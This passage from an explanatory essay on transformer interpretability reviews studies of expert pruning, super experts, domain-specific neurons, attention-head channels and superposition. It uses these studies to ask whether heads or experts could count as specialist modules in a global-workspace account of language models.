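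| Outputs | Average | Change without the first | Change without the second | Change without the third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 3, 10 | 7 | 0.5 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 8, 3, −10 | 0.33 | 3.83 | 1.33 | 5.17 |

The outputs are the same size in both rows, but the first expert is the easiest to replace in one and the second in the other. In general, if an expert has weight $w_i$ and output $f_i$, and $c$ is the original mixture, removing it without a replacement changes the layer's output by

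$$\frac{w_i}{1 - w_i}\,\lVert f_i - c \rVert$$

An expert is easy to replace if its output is close to the mixture, however large that output is. Song and Zheng extended the formula to include the expert that the router brings in as a replacement, and removed the experts with the lowest scores. In two models, results on nine tasks were 2.1 to 5.6 points better than with REAP, which ranks experts by the size of their contributions. But the formula is exact only when one expert is removed from one layer. Removing several experts together can do more or less damage than the sum of their separate effects, and an expert's replacement may also be removed.

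### A few experts that everything depends on

In *Finding Fantastic Experts in MoEs*, Jaiswal, Wang and colleagues (2025) removed experts from Mixtral one at a time. Many removals made almost no difference, but a few sharply worsened the model's predictions, regardless of the task or dataset.

Su, Li and colleagues (2025) offer a likely explanation in *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*. They identified a handful of "super experts" in several models by their extremely large outputs. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 3 among its 6,144 experts. Removing them cut the model's accuracy on school mathematics problems from 89.6% to 42.4% and raised its perplexity on Wikipedia text from 8.7 to 59.9. Removing three random experts instead had no noticeable effect. Removing DeepSeek-R1's ten super experts cut its average over five tests of reasoning, mathematics and programming from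 75.6% to 1.8%.

Su and colleagues found the same super experts with every kind of text they tried, so these experts do not specialize in mathematics or any other subject. Further training after pretraining did not change which experts they were. At a few tokens, mainly those that serve as attention sinks, super experts write enormous values into the residual stream, and these values persist through nearly all the later layers. Heads need the values to identify the token they attend to by default. When Su and colleagues removed the super experts, the attention sinks collapsed and the heads spread their attention differently.

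A super expert makes a causal contribution, and producing these values is a recognizable operation. But the damage from removing it is weak evidence of how much information it supplies, because later layers may have learned to rely on a nearly constant signal. Zero ablation of heads is misleading for the same reason. One test would be to remove the expert and write its usual values back into the stream. If performance recovered, a fixed signal could replace the expert.

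In *Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (2025), removing the 40 experts that contributed most to arithmetic reduced a model's accuracy on mathematics problems from 65% to zero. Removing the 70 that contributed least, about 27% of the total, reduced it by only 14%. The top 40 may include arithmetic specialists, experts necessary for every task, or both. Only tests on other tasks could distinguish the two.

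### What models keep and lose

*REAP the Experts* (Lasby, Lazarevich and colleagues, 2025) introduced REAP, a pruning method that scores each expert by its contribution, $g_i(x)\lVert E_i(x)\rVert$, averaged over the tokens it receives. An expert that is rarely active can therefore still score highly. Lasby and colleagues measured these contributions on a sample of text (the calibration text) and removed the lowest-scoring 25% or 50% of experts in each layer without retraining the model.

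Jha (2026), in *Half the Experts, All the Code*, applied REAP and other methods to two models, using calibration text that was mostly about programming. Several experiments that removed half the experts found similar patterns:

| Model and study | Largely kept | Partly lost |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-480B, Lasby and colleagues | Programming: 63.6% → 61.9% | Multiple-choice questions: 75.0% → 69.2% |
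| Kimi-K2, Lasby and colleagues | Programming: 63.1% → 62.4% | Multiple-choice questions: 78.0% → 64.3% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, Jha | HumanEval+ (programming): 89.0% → 89.6% | Perplexity on general chat: 5.2 → 12.0 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, Song and Zheng | Competition mathematics: 76.3% → 75.0% | Graduate-level knowledge: 62.8% → 49.2% |

Even within programming, the loss depended on the test. In Jha's experiment, the same pruning lowered the model's score on MBPP+, another set of Python problems, from 77.2% to 72.8%. With a quarter of its experts left, the model scored 78.7% on HumanEval+. *Reasoning Again with a Quarter of the Experts* (2026) reports that pruning a different model to 64 of its 256 experts per layer broke it.

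The results in the table show that a model doesn't need all its experts equally for every task. They fit the idea that some experts matter mainly for programming and others mainly for general knowledge. They would also fit the idea that knowledge is spread over many experts, while programming relies on a smaller number that most tasks share. The calibration text in these experiments favoured programming or mathematics, so experts that matter only for other tasks were more likely to be removed.

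Changing the calibration text gives something closer to a double dissociation. When Lasby and colleagues used general web text instead of programming text, the pruned models did slightly better on multiple-choice questions, but their programming performance collapsed, in some cases to 0%. This suggests that the two abilities depend partly on different experts. However, *How to Score Experts for One-Shot MoE Expert Pruning* (2026) reports that the collapse depends on the method of scoring experts. After calibration on general web text, pruning by any of several common scores, including how often the router selects an expert, left Qwen3 almost unable to program. Pruning by the average size of each expert's output kept its programming performance close to the full model's. That score could therefore identify the experts that matter for programming from general text.

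Jha also tested whether the experts most specific to programming are the ones to keep. For each expert, he divided its contribution on programming text by its contribution on general text, and kept the half with the highest ratios. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B then solved 20.1% of the HumanEval+ problems, slightly below the 26.8% average for three random selections. Gemma-4-26B-A4B solved 64.0%, much more than with random selections but far less than the 89.0% with the best method. Jha concludes that programming also needs experts that contribute to every kind of text, because they handle things like syntax and formatting.

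Super experts could explain some of this result. An expert that writes the same large values in all kinds of text has a ratio close to 1 and may not be selected. Random selection is also likely to remove such experts. If a model has three of them, keeping a random half of all its experts removes at least one about seven times out of eight. The collapse after random removal therefore doesn't prove that ordinary experts have distinct jobs.

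### Where the lost abilities were

If pruning removed specialists that certain problems need, the pruned model should fail the problems for which the full model relied most on the removed experts. Jha checked this for the model with a quarter of its experts left. On problems the pruned model solved, the full model had given roughly half or more of its routing weight to the removed experts. On problems it failed, that share was only 1.0 percentage point higher, a difference that could be due to chance. Most of the damage therefore seems to be a general loss of capacity, not the loss of a particular expert for each problem.

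Jha also tried to measure each expert's causal importance by switching off a random half of the experts and comparing the result with switching off the other half, repeating this 2,000 times. Two independent parts of the data should have produced the same list of important experts. But their top-64 lists shared only 16.7 experts on average, and chance alone would give 16. Individual effects may be tiny, or they may depend on which other experts are present. In either case, the experiment could not establish what a single expert contributes.

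Some abilities lost when experts are deleted were not stored only in those experts. Jha trained the most heavily pruned model on 1,863 answers from the full model, changing only the router, the attention layers and other parts that every token passes through. The pruned model's perplexity on general chat fell from 30.9 to 9.4, and its HumanEval+ score rose from 78.7% to 84.1%. The retrained parts may have learned to replace what was missing or to make better use of the remaining experts.

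Jaiswal and colleagues suspected that pruning mainly damages a model's ability to follow instructions. After they removed half of Mixtral's experts in one step, its MMLU score fell from 60.0% to 18.9%. Guessing among the four options would give 25%, so the model must often have failed to give a usable answer. With worked examples in the prompt, pruned models lost much less. Examples don't change a model's parameters, so this result is stronger evidence than recovery after retraining that some of the knowledge was still there. A lower score on a knowledge test can therefore partly reflect a reduced ability to follow the test's instructions.

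Attempts to merge experts provide some evidence that experts differ in what they do. Merging replaces two or more experts with an average of their parameters. Suppose two experts output 4 and 0, and the router weights them 90% to 10% at one token and 10% to 90% at another. The original outputs are 3.6 and 0.4, but a merged expert that always outputs 2 can't produce either. Lasby and colleagues found that merging often preserved accuracy on multiple-choice questions better than pruning, which removes experts, but was usually worse for writing code. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, one merging method that halved the number of experts reduced the programming score from 55.8% to 36.4%, while the pruning method REAP reduced it only to 54.1%. This suggests that experts are not simply copies of each other, though they can differ without having functions that people would recognize.

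Herbst and colleagues label experts but don't remove them, and the pruning studies remove many experts without establishing what each one does. A better test of specialization would combine the two methods. For example, researchers could remove the LaTeX expert and count how often the model leaves a bracket open. They could then compare this with the effect on other text and the effect of removing other experts from the same layer. If only bracket closing got worse, that would be much stronger evidence of a specialist than either a good label or a selective loss after removing half the model's experts.

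## Checking whether a different grouping of parts fits better

Removing the LaTeX expert would be a good test only if one whole expert handles closing brackets. A few of its neurons might do the whole task, or the task might be spread across neurons in ten experts. The same doubt applies to attention heads, since GPT-2 small needs many heads to complete a sentence about Mary and John. Researchers have therefore looked for specialists smaller than a head or an expert, or made up of parts of several.

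### Boundaries that affect the computation

Some boundaries between parts of a transformer affect what it computes, while others are only notation. The boundary between two heads affects the computation because each head has its own softmax. A head applies the same attention weight $a_{ij}$ to everything it moves from position $j$ to position $i$, so moving a value dimension to another head would change the attention weights applied to it. The boundary between two experts also affects the computation because the router selects each expert as a whole, so moving a neuron to another expert would change which tokens it runs on.

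Within a head, the individual dimensions of the value vector have no such boundaries. Take any rotation $R$ of these dimensions, and write $R^{-1}$ for the rotation that undoes it. If someone replaces $W_V$ with $R W_V$ and $W_O$ with $W_O R^{-1}$, the head's output is

$$\begin{aligned}(W_O R^{-1}) \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\,(R W_V)\, x_j &= W_O\,(R^{-1} R) \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij} W_V x_j \\ &= W_O \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij} W_V x_j\end{aligned}$$

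The rotation can move out of the sum because the attention weights are ordinary numbers, and the new output matrix then cancels it exactly. For example, a value vector of (3, 4) may become (5, 0) without changing the head's output. Asking what a head's third value dimension specializes in therefore makes no sense, because an equally accurate description of the same head has a different third dimension. The neurons of a feed-forward network can't be rotated this way, because Swish acts on each neuron separately and a rotation would change what the network computes.

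Heads and experts can still be divided further. An expert's output is a sum over its neurons, so one could split an expert into two half-sized ones that the router always selects together, with the same weight, and the model would behave exactly as before. A head could likewise be split into two heads with the same attention pattern and half the value dimensions each. An expert's neurons all run on the same tokens by design, but they don't necessarily serve the same function.

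### Domain neurons in mixed experts

Zhou, Zheng and colleagues looked for domain specialists among single neurons in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, a preprint dated November 2026. They ran six models, including OLMoE, on nine kinds of text. One was code, and the other eight were chat, mathematics, medicine and Chinese, each as free-form text and as multiple-choice questions. They scored a neuron's importance for one kind of text as

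$$I_i = \lVert w_i \rVert \sqrt{\sum_t \bigl(g(t)\, h_i(t)\bigr)^2}$$

Here $h_i(t)$ is the neuron's activity at token $t$, $g(t)$ is the weight the router gives the neuron's expert at that token, and $w_i$ is the neuron's column in $W_{\text{down}}$. Suppose $w_i$ has length 2 and two tokens reach the expert, with router weights of 0.5 and 0.25 and neuron activities of 4 and −6. The products are 2 and −1.5, so the score is $2 \times \sqrt{4 + 2.25} = 5$.

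For each kind of text, the researchers selected the top 6.25% of neurons in every layer, once using 64 documents and once using 64 different ones. The two sets for the same kind of text shared 58–74% of their neurons, depending on the model. Sets for different kinds shared 15–24%, and random sets would share about 6%. The table shows the results for two models, along with several controls.

| Overlap between two sets of neurons | Qwen3-30B-A3B | Qwen1.5-MoE |
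|---|---|---|
| Same kind of text | 66% | 58% |
| Same kind, if only the number of neurons per expert matched | 38% | 18% |
| Different kinds of text | 16% | 15% |
| Different kinds, if only routing differed | 29% | 49% |
| Same kind, shared tokens only | 72% | 74% |
| Different kinds, shared tokens only | 29% | 36% |

The second row keeps the number of selected neurons in each expert but picks the neurons at random. The real overlap is much higher, so the two samples agree on particular neurons and not just on experts. The fourth row assumes that the neurons in an expert have the same ranking for every kind of text. Different kinds of text would then share far more neurons than they did, so routing alone can't explain the difference between them.

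Vocabulary might instead explain why samples of the same kind of text share more neurons. To check this, Zhou and colleagues counted only tokens that occurred in all the samples. The overlap between different kinds of text rose, so common tokens account for some of the sharing. But the gap between same and different kinds kept 74–91% of its original size in the six models, which suggests that the same token uses partly different neurons in different contexts. This control is rather thin, because only 6 to 11 tokens occurred in all the samples. These were probably mostly punctuation, since they had to appear in Chinese text too. The control also doesn't equalize how often each token occurs, so the sets of neurons could still differ because one symbol is common in mathematics and another in chat.

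The selected neurons depended on the text's format as well as its subject. Free-form and multiple-choice texts on the same subject shared about 35% of their selected neurons, averaged over several selection sizes, compared with over 60% for two samples in the same format.

The neurons for one kind of text were concentrated in relatively few experts, and the 10% of experts with the most of these neurons held 42–74% of them. To find out whether each kind of text had its own experts, the researchers looked at exclusive neurons, which were selected for only one kind. They called an expert enriched for mathematics, for example, if mathematics neurons made up a significantly larger share of the exclusive neurons in that expert than in the whole layer. On average, 13–23% of experts were enriched for a given kind of text, and they held 66–83% of the neurons exclusive to it. In OLMoE, the enriched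 experts handled 30% of the routed tokens in their own kind of text and 17% in the others.

This could explain why routing records can show domain preferences even though most experts process every kind of text. It also suggests expert boundaries are far from arbitrary. With nine kinds of text, those percentages mean the average expert is enriched for only one or two.

The importance score measures only the size of a neuron's output, not whether the model depends on it. To test dependence, Zhou and colleagues removed the 10% of neurons that scored highest for one kind of text at a time. Without its code neurons, no model solved more than 0.4% of the problems in either of two programming tests, and Qwen3.5's score on HumanEval fell from 98% to zero. Removing a random 10% of neurons never lowered a model's score by more than 16 points on any task, so the choice of neurons clearly matters.

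The researchers tested each damaged model only on tasks that matched the neurons they had removed. They also kept neurons in a set even if those neurons were important for other kinds of text, so the highest-scoring tenth may include some that every task needs, like the super experts. A model without its code neurons might do as badly at mathematics or medicine as it does at code. Until someone tests this, the experiment doesn't establish even a single dissociation.

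Zhou and colleagues also followed the neurons through training. Between successive snapshots of OLMoE's pretraining, the ranking of neurons by importance had a median correlation of 0.94, and the ranking of experts by the total importance of their neurons had a median correlation of 0.99. They conclude that training keeps reorganizing neurons inside fairly stable experts. But a total over 1,024 neurons fluctuates less than a single neuron does, and from the first snapshot to the last, the expert ranking changed almost as much as the neuron ranking (correlations of 0.43 and 0.34). After 20 billion tokens, overlap was already about 50 percentage points higher between texts of the same kind than between texts of different kinds. This gap barely changed afterward, although many of the neurons responsible for it did. Most of the later training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant had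 little effect on the rankings.

### Groups of neurons in dense models

In *MoEfication*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2021) split the feed-forward neurons of trained dense models into groups that served as experts, and added routers to choose among them. The models used only 10–30% of their feed-forward parameters for each input and kept over 95% of their performance on various tasks. Most neurons are therefore dispensable for any one input, but this doesn't mean that each group has a recognizable function.

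In *Emergent Modularity in Pre-trained Transformers*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2023) looked for such functions in two models. Switch Transformer already had experts, but T5 is a dense model, so they divided its neurons into groups with the MoEfication method. They used 576 small tests, most of which measured whether a neuron's activity could distinguish two senses of a word. Others concerned facts or standard language tasks, such as judging the sentiment of a sentence. For each test, they picked the best 1% of neurons in a layer and counted the groups that contained significantly more of these neurons than chance would predict.

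| Type of test | T5, random groups | T5, MoEfication groups | Switch, random groups | Switch, experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word senses | 25% | 34% | 23% | 35% |
| Facts | 6% | 21% | 5% | 26% |
| Language tasks | 1% | 12% | 0.3% | 22% |

About a quarter of random groups of neurons qualified as specialists in word senses, because the tests overlap and the same neurons do well on many of them. The real groups still did better in every comparison. For T5, part of this advantage may come from the grouping method, MoEfication, which relies on correlations between neurons. Neurons that are active together will tend to do well on the same tests. This objection doesn't apply to the experts of Switch Transformer.

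The researchers then added random noise to the 10% of neuron groups in T5's last four layers that were most relevant to a set of language tasks, or about 3% of the groups in the whole model. Average accuracy fell by nearly 30 points, to about the level of guessing. When they disturbed more than about 6% of the neurons in these layers, noise in whole groups did more damage than noise in the same number of individually chosen neurons. Zhang and colleagues infer that the neurons in a group cooperate. This is important for the idea of a module because neurons that all matter for code, like those Zhou and colleagues listed, could work independently of each other.

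Experts' functions also settled much earlier in training than neurons' functions, after about 15% of the steps compared with 75%. Random groups of neurons settled more slowly than experts, so averaging over many neurons can't fully explain the difference.

Qiu, Huang and Fu (2023) later fine-tuned standard models as mixtures of experts built from such groups, without adding any parameters (*Unlocking Emergent Modularity in Large Language Models*). But the MoEfication method works only for models whose neurons use ReLU, which turns every negative number into exactly zero. Many recent models use Swish instead, so the results for T5 may not apply to them.

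### Jobs shared between heads

Superposition, the storage of concepts in overlapping directions, may have a counterpart in attention heads. *Gated Attention Blocks* describes the possibility that an attention layer carries out more behaviours than it has heads.

Suppose a layer has to complete the phrases "keep it in mind", "keep it at bay" and "keep it under wraps" by attending from the preposition back to "keep". *An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition* explains why a single head can't complete all three. The head's output depends on the preposition only through the attention weight, which scales what the head reads from "keep". The same next word therefore gets the largest boost after every preposition.

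Two heads are enough to handle the three phrases, although three heads could each handle one. In this invented example, head 1 adds 3 points to "mind" and 2 to "wraps" when it attends to "keep", and head 2 adds 3 points to "bay" and 2 to "wraps".

| Preposition | Heads that attend to "keep" | "mind" | "bay" | "wraps" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| in | 1 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| at | 2 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| under | 1 and 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |

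Neither head promotes "wraps" most strongly, and the model produces it only when both are active. If a researcher removed head 1, the model would write "keep it under bay". Someone who studied the heads separately would call both polysemantic and miss the specialist for the third phrase, which is a combination of heads.

It is still unclear how often real models do this, because most of the evidence comes from toy models, which are easy to misread. For example, one toy task had seemed to need more than two heads, but Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — July 2023* gave a solution with two, one that copies and one that does the opposite. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues describe attention superposition as a research priority partly inspired by a toy model, and they present their own work on it as preliminary.

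### Channels between heads

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, divided heads into smaller parts. In GPT-2 small, the product $W_O W_V$, which determines what a head writes, is a matrix of 768 by 768 numbers. A standard technique called singular value decomposition rewrites it as a sum of 64 components:

$$W_O W_V = \sum_{k=1}^{64} s_k\, u_k v_k^{\top}$$

Each component takes the dot product of the head's input vector with $v_k$, multiplies it by $s_k$, and writes the result in direction $u_k$. Rotating the value dimensions doesn't affect these components, because the rotation cancels in the product $W_O W_V$.

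To find out which heads communicate, Merullo and colleagues used a score that Elhage and colleagues had introduced:

$$\frac{\lVert B A \rVert}{\lVert A \rVert\, \lVert B \rVert}$$

$A$ is the matrix an earlier head writes with, and $B$ is a matrix a later head reads with. The score is high if the later head reads the directions in which the earlier one writes. Scores for whole heads were mostly noise, and pairs of heads that interact in the indirect-object circuit didn't reliably score higher than random pairs. Scores for individual components were much clearer. In one S-inhibition head, for example, a single component's score with a name-mover head was five standard deviations above the average for the S-inhibition head's components.

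The researchers then removed the highest-scoring component from one S-inhibition head at a time. For three of the four heads, this significantly weakened the name mover's preference for "Mary" over "John", typically by 7–14%. They also replaced a head's entire output with a vector in the component's direction. By varying only the vector's length and sign, they could make the name mover avoid either the first or the second name, regardless of what the names were. This agrees with Wang and colleagues' finding that S-inhibition heads mainly pass on a position.

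They also tried a task in which the model reads a shopping list, reads it again in a different order with one item missing, and has to supply that item. Adjusting three inhibition components raised accuracy on lists of three from 64% to 86%, which suggests that the channel can select items of many kinds, not only names. However, the researchers set the components using the position of the correct answer, so the gain doesn't show that the model could have done better by itself.

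Such a channel is smaller than a head, but it connects heads in different layers, so neither a single head nor a group of whole heads matches it exactly. It is uncertain how general these channels are. Merullo and colleagues found them where one head influences another's queries or values, but not where it influences the other's keys, as a previous-token head does to help an induction head. They also started from a circuit that others had worked out. Their scores for queries and keys can't be calculated directly in models that use rotary position embeddings, a common recent way of encoding word order.

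The components may also fail to match a head's jobs, because the decomposition requires their directions to be at right angles, but the directions used for different jobs need not be. *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing* (2024) argues that a head can detect more kinds of information than it has dimensions by representing each kind as a combination of a few components. No single component would then have a job of its own. The same paper notes that some heads, such as those that detect identical tokens, may not work by detecting a few particular directions.

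### One correct division or several

A network may have a single correct division into functional parts, which researchers have to discover, or the right division may depend on what someone wants to explain.

The best argument that a correct division exists is that some divisions are plainly worse than others. Random groups of neurons did worse than experts in all of Zhang and colleagues' comparisons. Independent methods can also identify the same parts. Wang and colleagues found the S-inhibition heads by replacing their activity, and Merullo and colleagues traced the connections of these heads in the weights. If some parts interact strongly with each other and only weakly with the rest, grouping them correctly should help a researcher predict the effects of new interventions, while other groupings will require more and more exceptions.

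One argument for the other view is that the results depend on choices that the network doesn't determine. Zhou and colleagues would have obtained different sets of neurons if they had selected the top 1% or sorted texts only by format, and nothing about the model makes 6.25% the right threshold. Zhang and colleagues admit that their three functions overlap and that transformers may need different categories. They add that modules could vary in size or contain smaller modules. Experts may be a useful grouping for an engineer who wants a smaller model, but explaining why the model wrote "Mary" may require channels.

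This second argument doesn't make the divisions subjective. A map of river basins and a map of dialects divide the same country differently, and the reader's purpose determines which one is useful, but either map can be wrong.

In one pruning comparison, dividing a model into neurons worked about as well as dividing it into experts. Zhou and colleagues ranked neurons by their importance for eleven kinds of text and removed the lowest-ranked in each layer, whichever expert they belonged to. GLM-4.7-Flash kept 95.61% of its original performance on average over 13 tasks with a quarter of its neurons removed, and 95.71% with a quarter of its experts removed by REAP. The model without those neurons scored 69% on MMLU, compared with 62% for the one without those experts, but their programming scores were nearly the same. When half of the neurons or experts were removed from Qwen3-30B-A3B, the expert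 method kept 77% of performance overall, compared with 61% for the better of two neuron methods.

The comparison doesn't isolate the choice of unit, because REAP lets the router send tokens to the remaining experts, while the neuron methods leave the router unchanged. REAP and the neuron methods also used different calibration texts, which can affect scores. When Zhou and colleagues calibrated one of their neuron methods only on free-form text, the pruned Qwen3's MBPP score rose from 4% to 67%. So these results give little reason to regard either neurons or experts as the model's true units.

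Two ways of dividing a model into parts can predict its behavior equally well for different reasons. A head before and after a rotation of its value dimensions is the same head under two descriptions, so there is no further fact about which is right. Neurons and experts can both be real units, because experts are made of neurons. But if two groupings cut across each other, such as neurons sorted by subject and neurons sorted by format, they may predict equally well only because nobody has run an experiment that would distinguish them. Researchers could, for instance, remove the neurons that matter for medical multiple-choice questions and test whether the model loses more of its medical knowledge or more of its ability to answer multiple-choice questions on other subjects.

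If no experiment favors one way of dividing the model into parts over another, whether something is a specialist depends on the division used. An attention head might be one part of a specialist under one division and contain parts of several specialists under another. A claim that something is a specialist can still be true or false, but whoever makes it has to name the division and say what that division predicts.

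Allowing any grouping also makes specialists too easy to find. The 144 heads of GPT-2 small can form more than $10^{43}$ groups, so for almost any task, some groups will seem specialized by chance. Researchers should therefore check that a proposed group lets them predict what happens on texts and under interventions they didn't use to choose it. The group's members should also depend on each other more than on the rest of the network, since otherwise they are just separate parts that matter for the same task.

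## Counting specialists in a claim that a language model has a workspace

Anyone who says that a language model has the workspace of Baars's theory also has to say what its specialists are. The simplest proposal uses existing parts of the architecture, with heads or experts as the modules and the residual stream as the workspace. This has some appeal because all of these modules read from the stream and write to it, those in the same layer work in parallel, and later layers can use whatever earlier ones have written. The proposal also implies a definite number of specialists, so it is easy to see how each test for a module affects that number.

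### The naive count

OLMoE has 16 layers of 64 experts, so it has 1,024 candidate specialists. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 48 layers of 128, or 6,144. Both models use 8 experts per layer for each token, so a single token passes through 128 experts in OLMoE and 384 in Qwen3. Only 8 of these run at the same time, because each layer needs the output of the one before it. A long prompt activates more experts at once, but they process different tokens.

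The theory needs far fewer specialists than the thousands of candidates, so the large count may not be strong support for it. The philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2024) point out in *A Case for AI Consciousness* that a well-known 1998 model of the brain's workspace had just five main modules, for perception, long-term memory, evaluation, attention and movement. The difference suggests that an expert is a much smaller unit than the modules workspace theorists have in mind. The naive count is also the same for an untrained network.

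### The count under each test

The table applies the tests for a specialist module to the experts of both models, one test at a time.

| Test | OLMoE | Qwen3-30B-A3B | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,024 | 6,144 | Design |
| Selective input or function | Between very few and all | Between most of those tested and all | Data on routing and labels; judgement about how selective is enough |
| Causal contribution | Unknown | At least 3, removed as a group | Data from removals |
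| Same job across contexts | Unknown | Unknown | Data only on texts where experts are most active |
| Some independence | Unknown | Unknown | No direct measurement |
| Enough internal computation | All or none | All or none | Judgement |
| Parallel operation | 8 at a time per token | 8 at a time per token | Design |
| Exchange with a workspace | 512 | 3,328 | Data from a different model, plus an assumption |

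How many experts count as selective depends almost entirely on the standard. If any preference for certain tokens is enough, every expert passes. If each expert had to serve a single narrow topic, very few of OLMoE's would pass, since their features were usually spread over about eleven topics. Most of the experts tested in both models met an intermediate standard, which requires that a short label let a reader recognize the texts on which an expert is most active.

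Only three experts are known to make a causal contribution. They are Qwen3's super experts, and removing them cut the model's accuracy on school mathematics by more than half. The true number must be far higher, because removing the 3,072 experts that seemed least important, half of the total, also lowered overall performance by about a quarter. Nobody knows how many of those 3,072 were responsible. The three super experts are also poor examples of specialists, since a fixed signal might be able to replace them.

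The last row assumes that a workspace would span the same share of layers in OLMoE and Qwen3 as in Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that workspace-like contents in Claude Sonnet 4.5 appear about 38% of the way through the layers and end at about 92%. The workspace would then cover layers 7 to 14 of OLMoE and layers 19 to 44 of Qwen3. Experts in earlier layers could send information to it but not receive any in the same pass, and experts in later layers could only receive. That leaves 8 × 64 = 512 experts in OLMoE and 26 × 128 = 3,328 in Qwen3. The assumption is shaky because when Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, repeated the analysis on Qwen 3.6 27B, the boundaries were less clean, and the workspace layers seemed to consist of two or three overlapping bands.

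Researchers haven't run all the tests on the same experts, so these results can't simply be combined. Suppose, for illustration, that selectivity, contribution and consistency are independent of each other, and that half the experts pass each test. Then 64 of the 512 experts in OLMoE would pass all three, as would 416 of the 3,328 in Qwen3. Each test would have to reject nearly four in five experts before OLMoE had fewer than five specialists. A moderate error in the data would therefore make little difference to whether the model has enough specialists. The judgement about internal computation could change the answer, because if experts are too simple to count as modules, the total is zero regardless of the other results.

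The criteria for a specialist are harder for attention heads to meet. If at least 90% of GPT-2 small's 144 heads do several unrelated things, at most 14 could have a single job. Requiring a single job may be too strict, since some brain areas also have several. But there is more doubt about heads' internal computation than about experts'.

### Is the residual stream a workspace?

Even if enough heads or experts count as specialists, the proposal still needs the residual stream to behave like a workspace. One reason to doubt that it does is that parts of the model don't have to compete to write to it. In their 2023 report, as quoted by Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, Butlin, Long and colleagues required a workspace to have less capacity than all the modules that feed it put together. They contrasted this with "pairwise interactions such as Transformers", in which elements exchange information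 directly.

The stream does have a limited capacity, but that doesn't establish selection, which the theory also requires. Adding outputs loses information. If two experts write (3, 1) and (1, 3), the stream receives (4, 4), the same as if each had written (2, 2). There is also a weak form of competition, because each sublayer reads a rescaled copy of the stream. If the stream holds (3, 0) and an expert adds (0, 4), the vector rescaled to length 1 changes from (1, 0) to (0.6, 0.8). The new contribution makes the old one count for less but doesn't exclude it, whereas one reading of the Necker cube excludes the other.

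Broadcasting raises a different problem, and only for experts. Baars's workspace sends its contents to every specialist, but at each token, 56 of the 64 experts in an OLMoE layer and 120 of the 128 in a Qwen3 layer receive nothing. The best reply is that the router compares the token's vector with a vector for each expert, so every expert is in a sense checked, and those with nothing to contribute stay inactive. Baars's specialists also ignore messages they can't use. However, the router always selects the eight highest-scoring experts, regardless of how many could improve the prediction.

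Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini offer a weaker condition that might help. They imagine a conscious system that gains a module that can send information to the workspace but not receive any from it. This addition seems unlikely to make the system unconscious, so they require the workspace to reach only "sufficiently many" modules. It is unclear whether an eighth or a sixteenth of a layer's experts is sufficient. However, an expert that does not receive one token may receive the next, and attention can carry information from earlier tokens forward to it.

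The order of the layers is harder to overcome. A result computed in layer 20 can reach an expert in layer 3 only if it influences a generated token, which the model then reads as input. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each token can carry at most about 17 bits, while the vector it replaces contains thousands of numbers.

Many small messages can add up, though, and Dehaene and Naccache accept generated text as a partial substitute for the brain's recurrent loops. They also suggest that successive layers could imitate successive moments of processing in the brain. A later layer would then stand in for an earlier one that has received the broadcast, which works only if the two can do the same job. If the expert for chemical formulas is in layer 3 and no later expert resembles it, it can't respond to anything computed in layer 20 until the model has produced another token.

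A final objection is that a single head does too little to be a processor. Several heads together can do more, as in the circuit that completes the sentence about Mary and John, so one could reasonably count groups of heads as the modules. But this gives up the original proposal that each head is a module. Researchers would have to discover the groups, and could not infer how many there are from the 144 heads of GPT-2 small.

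### A smaller candidate for the workspace

The Anthropic paper avoids the problem of selection by looking for the workspace in a small part of the stream. It starts with what a model could put into words. For each layer $\ell$, the researchers calculated

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right]$$

Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the stream at layer $\ell$ and position $t$, and $h_{\text{final},t'}$ is the final stream at the same or a later position. The fraction measures how much a small change in the first alters the second, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over positions and 1,000 texts. Multiplying $J_\ell$ by the unembedding matrix gives one vector for each token in the vocabulary. Moving the stream in the direction of the "orange" vector makes the model more likely, on average, to output "orange" at some point, though not necessarily next.

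The J-space (named for the Jacobian, the mathematical term for such a table of effects) consists of all combinations of a small number of these vectors. Typically about 25 are active at once, and they account for at most 10% of the variation in the stream, so the J-space, unlike the whole stream, leaves most things out. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six were in the J-space at a time across all the workspace layers, and only one or two in any single layer.

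Interventions provide evidence that this small part matters. The researchers asked the model to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and name it. They then replaced the representation of its choice with that of another item. Replacing only the part inside the J-space put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials. Replacing the rest, which held over 90% of the representation's variance, did so in only 5%. When they removed the J-space's strongest contents, the model could still classify a text's sentiment and answer multiple-choice questions, but its accuracy on questions requiring two steps of reasoning fell to almost zero.

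On arithmetic problems, removing these contents did much less damage when the model could write out its intermediate steps. The researchers conclude that the written steps hold what the J-space would otherwise carry. This is some evidence that generated tokens can act as part of a workspace.

The J-space is therefore a much better candidate for a workspace than the residual stream as a whole. But the same paper makes no comparable claim about specialists and offers no evidence that the processing outside the J-space consists of encapsulated modules. Its authors don't think that language models reproduce the full architecture of the theory.

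### Heads that carry the workspace's contents

The experiment most relevant to counting heads examined how the J-space's contents move between positions. The researchers gave each head in the workspace layers two scores based on its weights. The first, the gain, measures how strongly the head passes on J-space vectors compared with random directions. The second measures how faithfully it does so, meaning whether the output resembles the input vector more than it resembles the other J-space vectors. The researchers called the 1% of heads that did best on both scores "broadcast heads".

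Some heads will always be in the top 1%, so the ranking alone proves little. The researchers therefore ranked the heads again for other sets of directions, including the J-space vectors after a random rotation that preserved the angles between them. The best heads for those sets scored much lower on both measures than the broadcast heads did for the J-space. The researchers then set the broadcast heads' output to zero and compared the effect with that of removing the same number of random heads from the same layers.

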